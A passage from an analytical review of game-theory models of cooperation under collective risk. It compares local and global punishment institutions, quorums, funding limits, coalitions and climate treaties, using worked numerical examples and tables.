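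The gradual rise of local fines depends on groups being small. Small random groups vary widely, so some contain a punisher even when the population has few. Larger groups look more like the population. With 10 punishers among 100 players, a defector in a group of four faces a working institution 28 per cent of the time, compared with only about 2 per cent in a group of 20, where the institution needs five punishers.

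Larger groups therefore need more punishers in the population before local fines start to have an effect. The table uses the 2013 rule that a quarter of a group must fund its institution, and it does not include the risk.

| Group size | Punishers a local institution needs | Punishers in the population before the expected fine exceeds the contribution | Before it exceeds the contribution and tax |
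|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 13 | 17 |
| 20 | 5 | 21 | 23 |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

In groups of 20, the expected fine rises much more steeply. It is about 0.006 at 10 punishers, 0.06 at 17 and 0.17 at 25. When the group is the whole population, there is no random sampling, so the expected fine is zero up to 24 punishers and 0.3 from 25 onwards, as it is for a global institution.

In groups of 20, local institutions still have some advantage, because they begin fining defectors before the population has 25 punishers. But exploration keeps only six punishers in a mostly cooperative population, and with so few, a defector in such a group would have about a one in a thousand chance of facing a working institution. A local institution in a larger group must therefore rely more on the risk itself, or on chance increases in the number of punishers. Enlarging a group also makes any one contribution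 less likely to be decisive.

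## Which assumptions about sanctions does the local advantage depend on?

The local advantage depends mainly on the quorum. In the 2013 model, one punisher can start an institution in a group of four, while a global institution needs 25 punishers. If a group needed two, local fines would almost disappear at the levels of punishment the model can sustain. The advantage also depends on fines being larger than the taxes that fund them, and on enforcement that never misses a defector or fines the wrong player.

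### How large a fine can a small tax support?

Fines in the 2013 model can reach thirty times the tax that funds them under either kind of institution, but the ratio is usually lower. In the cooperative state that local institutions sustain at a risk of 0.2, six punishers pay a total of 0.18 in tax and 14 defectors lose a total of about 0.73 in fines, a ratio of roughly 4 to 1.

An institution's fines can reasonably exceed its funding. A city, for example, can charge a driver much more for illegal parking than it spends on catching him. The assumption that enforcement costs the same however many people the institution fines is harder to defend. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, make the cost grow with the number of defectors. Their institution, an outside body that knows how many players cooperate, spends θ/*b* to reduce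 one defector's payoff by θ, where *b* measures how efficiently it punishes. To match the 2013 global institution when 25 punishers fund it and it fines 75 defectors, *b* would have to be 30.

*A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025) links fines to taxes much more tightly. Groups have eight members, of whom six must contribute and two must fund the institution. The funders are either punishers or rewarders. Both pay a tax of 0.03, but rewarders want the money to go to contributors. The majority of funders decides how the institution uses its money, and a tie splits it equally between the two uses. The institution can hand out or take away at most twice what it collects, so two punishers can impose fines totaling 0.12, shared among the group's defectors.

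With these smaller fines, local institutions help much less. The risk at which half of the groups succeed falls from about 0.755 without institutions to 0.695 with local fines, 0.675 with local rewards and 0.640 when funders vote between the two. In Garrido and colleagues' runs with 70 players, the population stayed near universal defection most of the time whenever the risk was below 0.5, although they emphasise the benefits at low risk. In the 2013 model, 56.6 per cent of groups succeeded with local fines at a risk of only 0.2.

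The limit on fines can't explain the whole difference, because the groups are also larger and, in the main comparison, players respond less strongly to differences in earnings. The paper also doesn't show whether local institutions keep their advantage when fines are limited, because it includes no global institution to compare them with. It cites the 2013 result as a reason to concentrate on local ones.

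In the running example, with six punishers in the population, limiting total fines to twice the tax and changing nothing else reduces a defector's expected fine from about 0.05 to about 0.01. At a risk of 0.2, cooperators could then keep up with defectors only if the population had about ten punishers. Exploration supplies about six, so the cooperative state would probably disappear.

In *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021) found something similar when they tied fines and rewards to revenue. In one set of runs with a multiplier of 2, group achievement under local institutions approached zero whether the institutions fined defectors, rewarded contributors or did both. A larger multiplier raised group achievement, especially with rewards.

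### Would local institutions win with equal budgets?

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that reruns the comparison with equal budgets. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) notes more generally that systematic comparisons of how institutional interventions affect social welfare remain limited.

Thefines that depend on revenue in the version by Sun and colleagues come closest to such a test. They report that local institutions did better than global ones at every level of risk, with both fixed and revenue-based incentives. Vasconcelos is a co-author, and the model keeps the 2013 payoffs and parameters. For fixed fines at a risk of 0.2, they report group achievement of 56.60 per cent under local institutions and 0.07 per cent under a global one, which almost exactly reproduces the earlier result.

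The result for revenue-based fines is less informative than it looks, because the global institution's worse performance follows almost directly from its design. As the equations stand, each group's punishers still pay for the fines in their own group instead of pooling money globally, but those fines take effect only if the whole population has enough punishers. In groups of four, the local quorum of one adds no restriction in practice, because a group without a punisher has no money for fines anyway. The global institution is therefore the local one with an extra condition, so it can never fine a defector more than the local institution would and often fines her less.

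A global institution that actually pooled its money would have an advantage. Suppose a population has six punishers, 80 cooperators and 14 defectors. The punishers together pay 0.18, which funds fines totalling 0.36 if an institution can impose fines worth twice its revenue. With a global fund and no quorum, each defector loses about 0.026. If each punisher's money stays in her own group, a defector loses only about 0.01 on average, because 63 per cent of punishers are in groups with nobody to fine. When nearly everyone defects, every punisher has someone to fine, so the average fine is the same under both arrangements.

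With equal budgets and no quorum, the global fund deters defectors at least as well as the local ones, and the threat of its fines also grows gradually as punishers become more common. The 2013 global institution does badly because it can't act until there are 25 punishers, but an institution can be global without such a rule.

Pooling would also help an institution whose budget does not depend on voluntary payments. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* (Góis, Santos and colleagues, 2019) gives each group a guaranteed budget and assumes that the institution already exists. In its main comparison, a group of ten has 0.25 to spend, so a lone defector loses 0.25, but nine defectors lose only about 0.028 each. Punishment therefore does little to start cooperation, though it helps to maintain it. The paper does not compare local and global institutions, but a shared fund could move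 money from groups without defectors to groups that need it.

The funding rules in these models differ too much for their results to answer the question about scope together.

| Model | Source of funding | Maximum fines per unit of funding | Compares local and global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Punishers | 30 | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues, revenue-based fines | Punishers | The multiplier, such as 1.4 or 3 | Yes, but without pooling |
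| Garrido and colleagues | Punishers and rewarders | 2 | No |
| Góis and colleagues | Guaranteed budget for each group | 1 | No |

A single fund could also be more selective than the 2013 global institution, which must fine every defector or none. According to *First carrot, then stick*, penalising many defectors is either very expensive or ineffective, because a limited budget is spread over too many of them. Johnson (2015), in *Escaping the tragedy of the commons through targeted punishment*, shows that a small number of punishers can move a population of defectors to cooperation if they choose their targets well.

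### Rewards make the funding problem clearer

The assumptions about funding matter even more when institutions pay rewards. Sun and colleagues replaced the fine of 0.3 with a reward of 0.3 for every contributor and kept the tax at 0.03. At a risk of 0.2, group achievement under local institutions rose from 56.60 to 99.87 per cent. Under a global institution it stayed at 0.07 per cent. This is because paying every contributor 0.3 changes the earnings gap between contributors and defectors as much as taking 0.3 from every defector.

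Local rewards do so well because they reverse second-order free-riding when rewarders are rare. A rewarder's group always has an institution because she funds it herself. She pays 0.13 in contribution and tax and gets 0.3 back. A cooperator receives the reward only if one of the other three members of her group is a rewarder. Rewarders therefore earn more than cooperators until they make up about half of the population.

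A group of four contributors can receive 1.2 in rewards from a single tax payment of 0.03. A fine can exceed the tax that funds it because the defector pays the fine, but a reward needs another source of money. The near-perfect success of local rewards is therefore better evidence of the effect of largely unfunded rewards than of an advantage of local institutions.

### Do small institutions need economies of scale?

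The 2013 model has no fixed costs, so an institution for four people costs each punisher the same as one for a hundred. Real enforcement usually needs a minimum of staff, records and expertise, however few members there are. A large institution can spread those costs over more people.

If every institution cost an extra 0.1 to run, a punisher acting alone in her group would pay 0.13 instead of 0.03, while each of 25 punishers sharing a global institution would pay 0.034. In a mostly cooperative population, exploration would then keep only one or two punishers under local institutions instead of six. At a risk of 0.2, cooperators need about two punishers to match defectors' earnings, so local institutions could barely sustain cooperation. The global institution would still fail because it would still need 25 punishers to begin.

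*Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* describes an experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues in which participants could set up an enforcing organisation at a fixed cost. Many groups did so and earned more as a result, but this outcome depended on group size, the return from the public good and whether participants thought the organisation was fair.

### What happens if a group needs two punishers?

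The smallest possible quorum in a group of four is one punisher. Raising it to two greatly lowers the expected fine, because a defector is then fined only if at least two of her three companions are punishers.

| | One punisher needed | Two punishers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fine with 6 punishers in 100 | 0.052 | 0.003 |
| Expected fine with 10 punishers | 0.083 | 0.008 |
| Expected fine with 25 punishers | 0.18 | 0.05 |
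| Punishers before the expected fine exceeds the contribution | 13 | 39 |
| Punishers before it exceeds the contribution and tax | 17 | 46 |

At a risk of 0.2, the population would need about 13 punishers for cooperators to earn as much as defectors, compared with two under the original quorum. Exploration supplies about six, so the cooperative state would no longer sustain itself. Long-run group achievement would probably fall from 56.6 per cent to near the global institution's 0.05 per cent. At a risk of 0.5, local fines would be too small to add much to the cooperation the risk already produces.

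Punishment would also spread much less easily. In a population of defectors at a risk of 0.2, punishers would start to earn more than defectors only once there were 35 of them. If players only imitated one another, the chance of punishers growing from 1 to 35 before dying out would be roughly one in 12 million. This is lower than the global institution's chance of reaching its quorum of 25, which is about one in five million.

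That comparison is a little unfair, because a local institution needs two punishers, which is half of a group, while the global institution needs 25, which is a quarter of the population. If the global institution also needed half, its chance of getting from 1 to 50 punishers would be about one in 200 billion. Local institutions would keep their relative advantage, but neither kind would help much at low risk.

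The global result is just as sensitive to the global quorum. If a global institution needed only five punishers, the six that exploration supplies in a cooperative population would often be enough, and every defector would then face the full fine of 0.3. However, five punishers would together pay only 0.15 in taxes to support fines totaling up to 28.5, so lowering the global quorum makes sense only if the model also links taxes and fines more realistically.

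The same problem arises in a model of protection against collective loss when the quorum is above one. In *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied players who pay extra to reduce the whole group's risk, where the protection works only if the group has at least two of them. When nearly everyone defects, a protector almost never meets another, so more effective protection doesn't help the strategy spread. Once protectors are common enough, they can persist alongside defectors. Similarly, a larger fine would do almost nothing for the first punisher in a population where each group needs two punishers.

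A protector whose payment completes the quorum reduces her own risk, so she can earn more than a cooperator who doesn't pay. A punisher in the 2013 model, who pays for fines instead, always earns 0.03 less than a cooperator.

### Can players respond to the institution?

A higher quorum does much less harm in the model from García and Traulsen's *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (2019). The model is an ordinary public goods game, without a collective-risk threshold, in which players can see whether an institution exists before they decide whether to contribute. Raising the quorum from one to two in groups of five increased the share of players who supported the institution from about 23 to 43 per cent. The institution was in place in 72 per cent of groups, compared with 73 per cent before.

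The supporters coexist with opportunists, who contribute only when the institution exists. Second-order free-riding is risky for an opportunist because if her group has no supporter, nobody contributes and she earns nothing. With a quorum of one, the two strategies earn the same when *x*⁴ = 0.7/2, where *x* is the share of opportunists, 0.7 is the cost of support and 2 is what each player gains if everyone contributes. The share of opportunists is then about 0.77, and the remaining 23 per cent or so are supporters.

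Small groups matter less under these rules. In groups of 20, the same calculation gives only about 5 per cent supporters, but about 67 per cent of groups still have an institution. Cooperators in the 2013 model contribute whether or not an institution exists, so they lose nothing when punishers disappear from their group.

García and Traulsen also charge supporters only if enough of them come forward. In the 2013 model, punishers pay the tax even if their institution never acts. Refunding the tax when the quorum isn't met would make no difference to a local punisher in a group of four, who always meets the quorum alone, but it would help a global institution. Below the quorum, punishers would earn the same as cooperators, and in a mostly cooperative population exploration would gradually raise their number towards 25. At a risk of 0.5, the global institution could then operate some of the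 time instead of almost never.

### What if enforcement is imperfect?

In the 2013 model, a working institution detects every defector at no extra cost. If it caught only half of them, the expected local fine with six punishers would fall from 0.052 to 0.026. At a risk of 0.2, cooperators would still do as well as defectors at some level of cooperation until about three-quarters of defectors escaped detection. The population would become more likely to slide back into defection well before then.

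Real people may need more certainty than this calculation implies. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size*, ran a collective-risk experiment with groups of two, five and ten. Players started with 20 units and could give 0, 1 or 2 in each of ten rounds. The group's target was an average of 10 units per player. Anyone who gave nothing in a round lost 3 units with a set probability, and the group shared a cost of 1 unit for each fine.

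In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, players who faced no fines contributed an average of 7.6 units in groups of two, 4.8 in groups of five and 4.0 in groups of ten. When fines were certain, the average was at least 10 in all three group sizes. But fines had a marked effect only when they were very likely, and players who gave nothing tended to underestimate their chance of being fined. Larger groups needed fines to be more certain in order to succeed, though only 16 groups of ten took part across all conditions. These results suggest that small groups can succeed with weaker enforcement, but the experiment did not vary the reach of the institution, and players did not have to fund it in advance.

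It is unclear whether local or global institutions can detect free-riders more cheaply. Jiang and colleagues cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that free-riding is easier to miss in a large group. But Sun and colleagues note that local incentives require additional information, and they leave the cost of collecting it to future work. If each group had to pay for its own monitoring, that cost would work like the fixed cost above.

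Mistaken fines would particularly disadvantage local punishers. Suppose a working institution wrongly fines 5 per cent of contributors. A punisher always risks a wrongful fine because her own payment creates the institution, while a cooperator risks one only if someone else in her group is a punisher. With six punishers in the population, this difference in risk would increase the punisher's disadvantage from 0.03 to about 0.042, and exploration would maintain only about four punishers. A global institution would wrongly fine cooperators and punishers at the same rate.

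Some players may also pay to punish contributors. When García and Traulsen allowed this in a version of the model where players could not see which institutions existed, cooperation fell by 6 per cent. When players could see the institutions and respond to them, those that punished contributors no longer threatened cooperation. García and Traulsen mention corruption as another danger but don't model it.

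A quorum of one would make local institutions easy to capture. If one member of a group of four can create an institution that fines defectors, one hostile member could use the same rule to create an institution that fines contributors. Capturing a global institution would require 25 players but would affect the whole population.

Local incentives may also benefit the local group at everyone else's expense. *The role of peer reward and punishment for public goods problems* reports an experiment in which players in one condition rewarded each other for mutual benefit within their local group instead of encouraging contributions to the wider public good. In that condition, switching to cooperation reduced the local group's welfare. This is only indirect evidence about institutions because the players rewarded each other directly.

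The 2013 model forms groups at random, but members of a real group may be able to leave. In the cooperative state at a risk of 0.2, about 78 per cent of groups have no punisher, so a defector who could choose her group would easily avoid a local fine, but she couldn't escape a global institution by changing groups. Leaving could also help local institutions, because groups that drive defectors away would reach their own thresholds more often and the defectors would face a greater risk of loss elsewhere. This would help only if groups can limit the benefits of success to their own members.

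## Does the advantage survive when everyone shares the same good?

Groups in the 2013 model keep the benefits of success to themselves, which no country can do with a stable climate. If everyone shared one target and one loss, the model's local institutions would probably lose most of their advantage, because players could no longer learn through imitation that contributing reduces their risk. Small agreements can still help protect a global good, but in the models that show this, they work through member-only benefits, better information or the threat that an agreement will collapse, rather than through fines funded by a few volunteers.

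### Group achievement and a world target

Group achievement differs from the probability of meeting a world target, and converting one into the other requires knowing how the groups' results combine.

The same behaviour gives different success rates depending on the rule for success. At a risk of 0.2, local institutions sustain a cooperative state with 86 contributors and 14 defectors, in which about 91 per cent of groups of four succeed. If the world were safe only when all 25 groups succeeded, it would be safe about 3 per cent of the time, because the 14 defectors would have to be in 14 different groups. If the world needed 75 contributors, whichever groups they were in, it would be safe 100 per cent of the time while the population stayed in this state.

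The number of groups that succeed can also vary while total contributions stay the same. With 75 contributors, all 25 groups succeed if each has three, but only 13 succeed if twelve groups have four, one has three and twelve have two. The atmosphere responds to total emissions, so the two cases would be equally good for the climate. In the 2013 model, two contributors in a failing group achieve nothing, whereas two countries that cut their emissions help the climate even if their neighbours do not.

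So a group achievement of 56.6 per cent could accompany either a high or a low chance of meeting a world target. Counting the groups differently wouldn't show which, because players would have different incentives if they shared one target.

### How a shared loss changes imitation

In groups of four, a cooperator's groups succeed more often than a defector's because each of the cooperator's groups has at least one contributor. Imitation therefore partly favors contributing.

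Suppose all 100 players share one threshold of 75 contributors and one loss. Cooperators and defectors then always face the same loss, so a defector who escapes the fine earns exactly 0.1 more than a cooperator, whether the risk is 0.2 or 0.9. Imitation therefore works as it would if there were no risk.

When everyone shares the same good, only fines can hold back defection, and local institutions don't produce enough of them. Exploration maintains about six punishers, which makes the expected local fine about 0.05. That is half of what a defector saves by not contributing, so defection spreads at every level of risk. Local institutions would still be easier to start than a global one, but neither would often meet the world target.

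Players who could work out the effect of their own contributions would behave differently. If the other 99 players each contribute independently, the chance that one more contribution decides the outcome is at most about 9 per cent. At a risk of 0.5, contributing reduces a player's expected loss by up to 0.046, and a fine of 0.054 would offset the rest of the cost. The expected local fine with six punishers is 0.052, which is almost enough to make these players cooperate. At a risk of 0.9, they would need a fine of only about 0.017.

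Local institutions therefore have poor prospects in this version partly because of how players learn. But even well-informed players have little reason to contribute when the risk is low, and the local advantage in the 2013 model was largest at low risk.

### A wide good and sanctions with limited reach

*Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions* (Bodnar and Salathé, 2012) studies a good that many players share when each punisher can fine only nearby players. It finds that sanctions with a longer reach always benefit the commons, which seems to contradict the 2013 result.

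Their players occupy fixed cells on a square grid whose opposite edges join. In each game, a randomly chosen player and several others within a set distance decide whether to contribute. The game multiplies each contribution and splits it among the participants other than the contributor. There is no threshold and no risk of collective ruin. Players can also stay out of the game and take a fixed payoff.

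Some contributors are also peer or pool punishers, and both kinds can fine only players within a certain distance. Bodnar and Salathé measure this limit with a coverage coefficient, the chance that two randomly chosen players in the same game are close enough to punish each other. At a coverage of 1, every punisher can reach every defector in the game. At 0.5, a defector's expected fine is half as large. Peer punishers also pay half as much on average because they reach fewer defectors, but a pool punisher's payment stays the same.

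Whether punishment holds depends on what happens when one defector appears in a population of punishers. In a game of *N* players, she saves the contribution *c* and expects to pay a fine *g* to each of the (*N* − 1)*C* punishers within reach, where *C* is the coverage. Peer punishment therefore keeps defectors out when

*C* > *c*/((*N* − 1)*g*)

Pool punishers also pay a fixed amount β into their fund, so a defector saves *c* + β compared with them. If each pool punisher adds a fine *b*, the condition becomes

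*C* > (*c* + β)/((*N* − 1)*b*)

One example is a five-player game with a contribution of 1, a fine of 0.5 from each punisher within reach and a pool payment of 0.5. In this game, peer punishment needs coverage above 50 per cent and pool punishment needs coverage above 75 per cent. The outcomes depend on whether the pool also fines contributors who don't pay into it.

| Coverage in the example | Pool fines only defectors | Pool also fines those who don't fund it |
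|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Strategies keep replacing one another | Strategies keep replacing one another |
| 50 to 75% | Mostly peer punishers | Mostly peer punishers |
| Above 75% | Mostly peer punishers | Pool punishers take over and remain |

The changes at 50 and 75 per cent are abrupt, and Bodnar and Salathé compare them to phase transitions, such as water freezing. A small increase in reach can turn a population in which no strategy lasts into one that mostly cooperates. The changes are sharper because Bodnar and Salathé assume that exploration is very rare. If exploration were as frequent as in the 2013 model, the population would probably change more gradually.

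Peer punishment doesn't offer permanent protection even above its threshold. When there are no defectors to fine, peer punishers and ordinary cooperators earn the same, so cooperators can slowly become more common by chance. Once too few peer punishers remain, defectors invade. Pool punishers who also fine second-order free-riders avoid this problem.

The benefit of reach follows fairly directly from the assumptions. A pool punisher pays β whether she can fine two players or two hundred, so extending her reach makes defection more costly without raising her own costs. If monitoring distant players cost more than monitoring neighbours, a longer reach might stop being worthwhile. The model shows that limited reach weakens sanctions, but not how far an institution should extend when monitoring costs rise with distance.

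Bodnar and Salathé's model is also less informative about whether countries would create sanctions than about whether existing sanctions would survive. In the model, players can leave the game. Those who stay out can replace defectors, and punishers can then replace those who stayed out. Countries could not establish sanctions this way, because nobody can opt out of a changing climate.

### Why do the two results not conflict?

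Bodnar and Salathé keep the good widely shared and vary how much of it the sanctions cover, whereas the 2013 model limits the good to a group of four and varies which institution imposes the fines.

Bodnar and Salathé's coverage coefficient would be 1 for both of the 2013 institutions. A local institution can already fine every defector in the group that shares the threshold. A global institution also fines defectors in other groups, but those groups' failures don't harm this one. The wider reach therefore brings no direct benefit, and the global quorum delays the first fine.

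Bodnar and Salathé's model has no quorum. Each pool punisher adds to the fine of every defector within reach, however few other punishers there are, so a longer reach never delays the start of enforcement. If the pool could act only when a quarter of the players within reach funded it, a shorter reach might help for the same reason as in the 2013 model.

| | Who shares the good | Whom sanctions can reach | Punishers needed before any fine |
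|---|---|---|---|
| Bodnar and Salathé | Everyone in a wide game | From a few players to everyone in the game | 1 |
| 2013 model, local institutions | A group of four | That group | 1 |
| 2013 model, global institution | A group of four | The whole population | 25 |

Together, the results suggest that sanctions should reach the people who share the good, and that an institution shouldn't need more supporters than it can keep. One local body might achieve both for a small fishery, but the two aims conflict for the atmosphere, because reaching everyone usually requires broad agreement.

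Many local institutions could also cover a global good between them. If 100 players share one good and each group of four polices only itself, the probability that two randomly chosen players can punish each other is only 3/99, or about 3 per cent. But a defector still has three potential punishers in her own group. If their combined fines exceed what she saves, she has no reason to defect, even though the other 96 players can't punish her.

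The total fine a defector faces is therefore what matters in Bodnar and Salathé's model, and complete coverage by a single institution is only one way to raise it. Every player on their grid has neighbours who might punish her, but some real regions may have no institution, and average coverage would not show that gap.

### Benefits that only members receive

Small agreements can also support a global good without fines if they give their members something that outsiders don't get. A country that reduces soot, for instance, slows climate change for everyone and gets cleaner air at home. These local benefits give countries a reason to join and contribute even though others share part of the gain.

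*Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier model by Hannam and others that uses this idea. In that model, countries can join a growing voluntary coalition, which offers one kind of private benefit to all members and another to those who contribute. Some of the public good also reaches outsiders, which reduces the incentive to join. Hannam and others concluded, with support from case studies, that many voluntary agreements can deepen international cooperation. Their model covered one kind of good, and the 2020 paper extends it to others and examines the dynamics behind the result.

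Players in the 2020 model can cooperate inside a coalition, defect inside it or stay outside, but none of them punish. Every coalition member pays a running cost, and cooperators also contribute. Each coalition produces a benefit that depends on its total contributions. Its members keep a fraction *e* of the benefit, and everyone, including outsiders, shares the rest.

Membership grows when members earn more than outsiders. Since both receive the public part, this condition reduces to

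member-only benefit per member > running cost + average contribution per member

In the main example, the running cost and the contribution are both 1, the largest benefit is 100, and members keep half of it. If they divide their half equally, each member of a fully cooperative coalition of *N* players receives 50/*N*. The cost and contribution total 2 per member, so the coalition keeps its members only if it has fewer than 25. In a population of 100, one coalition could not keep more than a quarter of the players for long. Several overlapping coalitions could include many more if each stayed small.

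The paper presents its conclusions as applying to the whole range of goods, from those that members can keep to themselves to those that everyone shares. But when *e* is zero, the member-only benefit is also zero, and members always earn less than outsiders. Coalitions then lose members, no matter how many coalitions there are. Having several coalitions may still make the remaining members more cooperative, but it can't get outsiders to join.

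### How overlapping coalitions reveal the value of contributing

Member-only benefits explain why players join, but Vasconcelos and colleagues were mainly interested in why members contribute after joining. Their players can't calculate the effect of a contribution, so they tend to imitate higher earners, as in the 2013 model.

With a single coalition, this always leads to defection, because cooperators and defectors receive the same benefits but defectors save the contribution. Cooperation declines even if each contribution of 1 would return 2 to the person who made it. Every member would then be better off contributing, but members see only that defectors earn 1 more.

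Several overlapping coalitions make the value of contributing visible in earnings, because cooperators and defectors belong to different sets of coalitions and the cooperators' coalitions have more contributions on average. Suppose 50 players are members and all coalitions are the same size, *N*. A cooperator's coalitions always include her own contribution, but she meets slightly fewer other cooperators than a defector does, because she is one of the cooperators herself. On average, a cooperator's coalition has (50 − *N*)/49 more contributions than a defector's. If benefits rise in proportion to contributions, that is also the share of a contribution's true effect that shows up in earnings.

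| Coalition size, with 50 members in all | Share of the effect visible in earnings | Return to the contributor needed per unit paid |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 1.09 |
| 8 | 86% | 1.17 |
| 25 | 51% | 1.96 |
| 50 | 0% | No return is enough |

Whether a coalition succeeds depends on its size relative to the total membership, not its absolute size. A coalition of eight fails if it includes every member, but coalitions of eight can succeed in a membership of 50. The same reasoning explains why a shared loss removes the effect of risk from the 2013 model. With groups of four in a population of 100, about 97 per cent of a contribution's average effect shows up as differences in earnings, compared with none in a single group of 100.

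In their simulations, Vasconcelos and colleagues controlled how fast coalitions grew as more players joined. With 50 members, one setting produced coalitions of eight instead of one of 50. Tighter limits on coalition size raised both participation and the share of members who cooperated. With a single coalition, the population spent most of its time near the point where nobody joins. Even with several coalitions, cooperation occasionally collapsed and then recovered.

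The membership condition gives the rough size of the improvement. At the setting where 50 members form coalitions of eight, coalitions grow to 25 when about 73 players have joined. Participation could therefore reach at most about 73 per cent if the members divided their half of the benefit equally, compared with at most 25 per cent for one coalition. Actual participation would be lower, because some members defect and each contributor gets a smaller return in a large coalition. With a single coalition, imitation drives participation below the 25 per cent limit and towards zero.

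These gains require contributing to be worthwhile for the contributor, because overlapping coalitions only help players recognise a private gain that already exists. If a country pays 1 to reduce emissions and gets back only 0.2, it correctly concludes that it would lose by contributing, and seeing more examples won't change that. This is a serious limit for climate policy, where much of the benefit of a country's effort goes to other countries.

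The model also makes overlapping membership look easy. A player's payoff is the average over her coalitions, so belonging to several is no more of a burden than belonging to one. She must also behave the same way in all of them, and every coalition plays the same game. Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss the last two assumptions and accept that running many coalitions may be inefficient. They suggest that reputation could keep a country's behaviour consistent, though a country might just as easily cooperate on methane and defect on coal.

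The good in this model is also only partly global. Each coalition produces its own benefit from its own contributions, and part of that benefit spills over. The coalitions have no shared worldwide threshold. According to the 2020 paper, the relation between the scale of the good and the scale of governing institutions needs further study.

### Two treaties instead of one

Economic models of environmental treaties come closer to representing a global good, because every country benefits from the total reduction in emissions. These models have no punishment fund. A country stays in an agreement because the other signatories would stop reducing their emissions if it left.

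Hagen and Eisenack (2014), in *International environmental agreements with asymmetric countries*, summarise a 2006 model in which Asheim and others divided identical countries into two regions. Each country can sign its own region's agreement or stay out, and the game repeats without end. The threatened punishments must be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the punishing countries would not prefer to forgive the offender and resume cooperation. This limits the size of an agreement, because suspending cooperation also hurts the countries that suspend it. Asheim and others found that two regional agreements can sustain more cooperating countries than a single agreement.

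Hagen and Eisenack's own model is simpler and shows more clearly how large the gain can be. Suppose there are 20 identical countries. Reducing emissions costs a country 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country that reduces emissions alone loses 2.5, so it won't do it. Four signatories acting together each gain 0.5, because each receives 4 at a cost of 3.5.

The agreement is stable with exactly four countries. If one leaves, the other three no longer gain from reducing their emissions, so they stop, and the country that left loses its 0.5. An agreement of five would not be stable, because a country could leave, keep the benefit of the other four's reductions and avoid the cost. Hagen and Eisenack call this a linchpin equilibrium, since the whole agreement depends on each signatory.

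With two separate agreements, the same thing happens in each.

| | One agreement | Two agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that reduce emissions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Gain for each signatory | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Gain for each outsider | 4 | 8 |
| Total gain for all 20 countries | 66 | 132 |

The second agreement doubles the gain, but outsiders still do best, and the total remains well below the 330 the countries would gain if all 20 took part. By the same logic, five agreements of four would include everyone. This is a much clearer case of small agreements protecting a global good than the 2013 model, because here each country benefits equally from reductions anywhere in the world.

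The result depends on each reduction being worth the same however many others there are. Hagen and Eisenack also examined benefits that fall as total reductions rise. Each agreement then has a preferred world total, and it doesn't care which countries provide it. With identical countries, an agreement of *k* countries prefers a total of

(1/2*d*)(1 − *c*/*k*)

where *c* is the cost of reducing emissions and *d* measures how quickly the benefit falls. If *c* is 3.5 and *d* is 0.05, an agreement of seven wants five countries in the world to reduce their emissions, while an agreement of five wants three. Once the first agreement supplies five reductions, the second has no reason to supply any. Hagen and Eisenack call the second a pseudo-agreement and conclude that total reductions are the same with two agreements as with one.

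This second case may be more realistic for climate change. If each additional degree of warming does more damage than the last, preventing the most extreme warming is worth the most, and further reductions are worth less. A threshold could have the opposite effect, making one more reduction extremely valuable when the world is close to missing its target. So whether several agreements help depends on how damage changes with emissions as well as on the agreements themselves.

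The number of countries also matters. Two agreements with four members each cover 40 per cent of 20 countries but only 4 per cent of 200. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* finds a similar pattern in a model where countries that did not join the first coalition can form a second. The two coalitions can include a majority when there are few countries, but both are small and leave most countries outside when there are many. One reading is that multiple coalitions help with regional problems such as acid rain but not with global ones such as climate change, which conflicts with the article's title.

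One large agreement is possible in some of these models. *Pareto-efficient climate agreements* shows that an efficient agreement, in which no country could do better without another doing worse, can be renegotiation-proof if countries care enough about the future. Countries in this model can choose any level of emissions, not just whether to reduce them. The peer-reviewed version, *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009), applies the result to agreements that include every country. The advantage of two regional treaties therefore does not hold in all repeated games.

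Small agreements may still be easier to enforce if they divide the problem by subject. *Contrasting Future Paths for an Evolving Global Climate Regime* compares a treaty that sets national emissions targets with a loose collection of smaller agreements, each covering one part of the problem and enforced in its own way. The single treaty may be more cost-effective, but the collection would probably sustain stronger action. This supports matching enforcement to particular activities, which does not require small groups of neighbouring countries.

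### When can local sanctions protect a global good?

None of these models combines volunteer-funded local fines with a single world threshold. The running example gives a rough idea of what meeting that threshold would require. Suppose that 100 players live in 25 regions of four, that they need 75 contributors in total, and that one punisher is enough to make everyone in a region contribute.

Nineteen enforcing regions would provide 76 contributors, which is enough even if the other six regions contribute nothing. Local sanctions therefore don't need to cover every region, provided the target doesn't require everyone to contribute.

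The 19 regions would also have a reason to keep enforcing if they knew exactly where the threshold was. At a risk of 0.2, enforcement costs a region 0.43 in contributions and tax. If one region stopped, the number of contributors would fall to 72, the world would miss its target, and the region's four members would face an expected loss of 0.8. Hagen and Eisenack's treaties are stable for the same reason. But if 20 regions enforced, none would be essential, and each would gain by stopping.

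Uncertainty about what others will do makes small regions less willing to enforce. A region will enforce only if the risk multiplied by its chance of deciding the outcome exceeds the cost per member, which is about 0.11. At a risk of 0.2, that chance must be at least 54 per cent. If everyone elsewhere contributes independently, a region of four has at most a 37 per cent chance, while a region of ten can reach about 79 per cent and a region of 20 can be almost certain to decide the outcome.

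Sharing one global good works against the small-group advantage in the 2013 result. A small group can start an institution with a single punisher, but it has little reason to enforce a world target that it can barely affect. A larger region has a bigger stake in the target but finds it harder to gather enough punishers. The best group size for a global good would therefore probably be larger than four, the size that does well when each group has its own good.

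Member-only benefits could make enforcement worthwhile for small regions. At a risk of 0.2, enforcement in a region of four reduces the expected loss by at most about 0.073 per member, compared with a cost of 0.1075. An extra local benefit of about 0.034 per member, a third of the contribution, would cover the difference. The good would then be partly local, which is closer to the 2013 model.

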